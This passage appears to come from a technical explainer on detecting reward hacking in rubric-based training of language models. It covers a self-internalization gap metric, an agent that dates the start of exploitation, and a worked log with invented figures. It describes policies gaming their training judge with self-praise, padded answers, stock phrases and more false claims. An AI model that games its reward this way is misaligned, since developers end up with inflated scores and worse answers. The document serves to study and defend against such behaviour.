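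Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric in view and without it. The self-internalization gap is the average difference per token:

gap = log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric

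If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it, that token contributes ln(0.45) − ln(0.60), or about −0.29, to the gap. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it.

In all four main runs, the gap followed the reference panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. The gap also came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak in every run, which is stronger evidence that the two move together, because any two measures that rise early in training will correlate. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of the run.

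In the weak-judge medical runs, for all three policy sizes, the checkpoint chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13% below the best checkpoint, as rated by the panel. The checkpoint chosen by the training judge's score was 0.45% to 1.81% below the best. Both losses are small, so these runs show that the gap can be used to find the peak, but not that missing the peak lowers the panel's score by much.

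Longer answers don't seem to explain the result, because length grew most in the runs with the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing. The answers written with the rubric in view also stayed good throughout. If they had become worse, the gap would mean little.

But the gap can't be used to detect problems that the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge, it kept closing until the end of the medical run, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78% of prompts. The gap measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can replace some of the stronger judge's grading but not the evaluation done without a rubric. Each check also requires generating 3,000 answers, which may take a lot of compute for a large policy.

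### Finding the start of exploitation in the logs

If none of these checks was running, a developer may have to work out afterwards when the exploitation began. Wang and colleagues built an agent to do this and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which the policy exploited a planted bias. The agent reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but can't see the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what trick the policy learned, and searches for the step when that trick became common.

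The table compares the agent with two alternatives that use the same underlying model, Qwen3.5-plus. One is Claude Code, a general coding agent. The other is a monitor that reads three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Planted bias | Actual start | Detection agent | Claude Code | Fixed monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polite closing, medical | 68 | 75 | 91 | Missed |
| "Feel free" phrases, medical | 91 | 86 | 96 | Missed |
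| Certain words, instructions | 116 | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Three-part layout, instructions | 301 | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Self-praise, medical | 460 | 454 | 474 | Missed |
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 482 | 490 | 332 |

The detection agent was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the three-part layout, which spread so gradually that its start could reasonably be placed anywhere from step 301 to step 443, depending on the threshold. The agent cost about 5 cents per run and the fixed monitor about 0.3 cents.

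All six runs contained exploitation, so this test can't show how often the agent would raise false alarms on runs without it. The agent's explanations were also less reliable than its dates. With a different version of the model, it dated the self-praise in the medical run to within one step but attributed the exploitation to a formatting template. A developer acting on that explanation would have penalized templates instead of self-praise.

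In an earlier trial with another model, the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints. It put the start of the exploitation at step 631 instead of 116, because the trick was obvious by the end. A person reading the logs can avoid this mistake by finding the suspicious pattern in late answers, counting how often it appears at widely spaced checkpoints, and then reading closely around the step where the count begins to rise.

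### Reading a training log

Suppose a developer trains a policy on medical rubrics and checks it every 50 steps on the same 300 prompts. The figures below are invented. The win rate is how often a judge that doesn't see the rubric prefers the policy's answer to the original model's.

| Step | Training judge | Stronger judge | Win rate without rubric | Words per answer | False claims per answer | Self-internalization gap |
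| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.40 | – | 210 | 0.6 | −0.30 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 58% | 240 | 0.6 | −0.24 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 61% | 280 | 0.6 | −0.20 |
| 150 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 57% | 350 | 0.7 | −0.18 |
| 200 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 49% | 460 | 1.0 | −0.17 |
| 250 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 41% | 610 | 1.4 | −0.18 |
| 300 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 33% | 790 | 1.9 | −0.20 |

The training judge's score rises at every check, so it can't show when to stop training. The stronger judge's score and the self-internalization gap both peak at step 200. But the win rate starts to fall after step 100, while both judges' rubric scores are still rising, which suggests that the rubric misses something that makes answers better. After step 200, the training judge's score keeps rising while the stronger judge's falls, so the policy is probably exploiting the training judge's mistakes as well.

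The developer should stop at step 250. With 300 comparisons, a win rate of 41% is about three standard errors below 50%, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The drop in the stronger judge's score from 0.54 to 0.51 is weaker evidence. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.25, each average has a standard error of about 0.014, and a drop of 0.03 could be partly due to chance.

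The developer should keep the checkpoint from step 100, although the stronger judge's score peaks at step 200. The win rates at steps 100 and 150 are too close to tell apart, but the answers at step 100 are shorter and contain slightly fewer false claims. The developer should confirm the choice on new prompts, because a checkpoint picked as the best of several usually looks a little better than it is.

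To repair the rubric, the developer can read answers from step 200 that win when judged with the rubric but lose when judged without it. If extra paragraphs are earning points, the rubric needs a deduction for each false claim, a word limit and fewer near-duplicate criteria. These answers are also useful in an attack-and-repair round because they show what this policy actually does.

To repair the judging, the developer can look at the criteria that the training judge marks as met at step 250 but the stronger judge marks as unmet. If most of them contain two requirements, splitting them may be enough. If the training judge also gets simple criteria wrong, the developer needs to replace it, even though a better judge costs more.

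Training can then restart from step 100 with 30% to 50% of the criteria hidden at each step. Comparing two short runs with the new rubric, one using the old judge and one using the better judge, would show whether the better judge is worth its cost.
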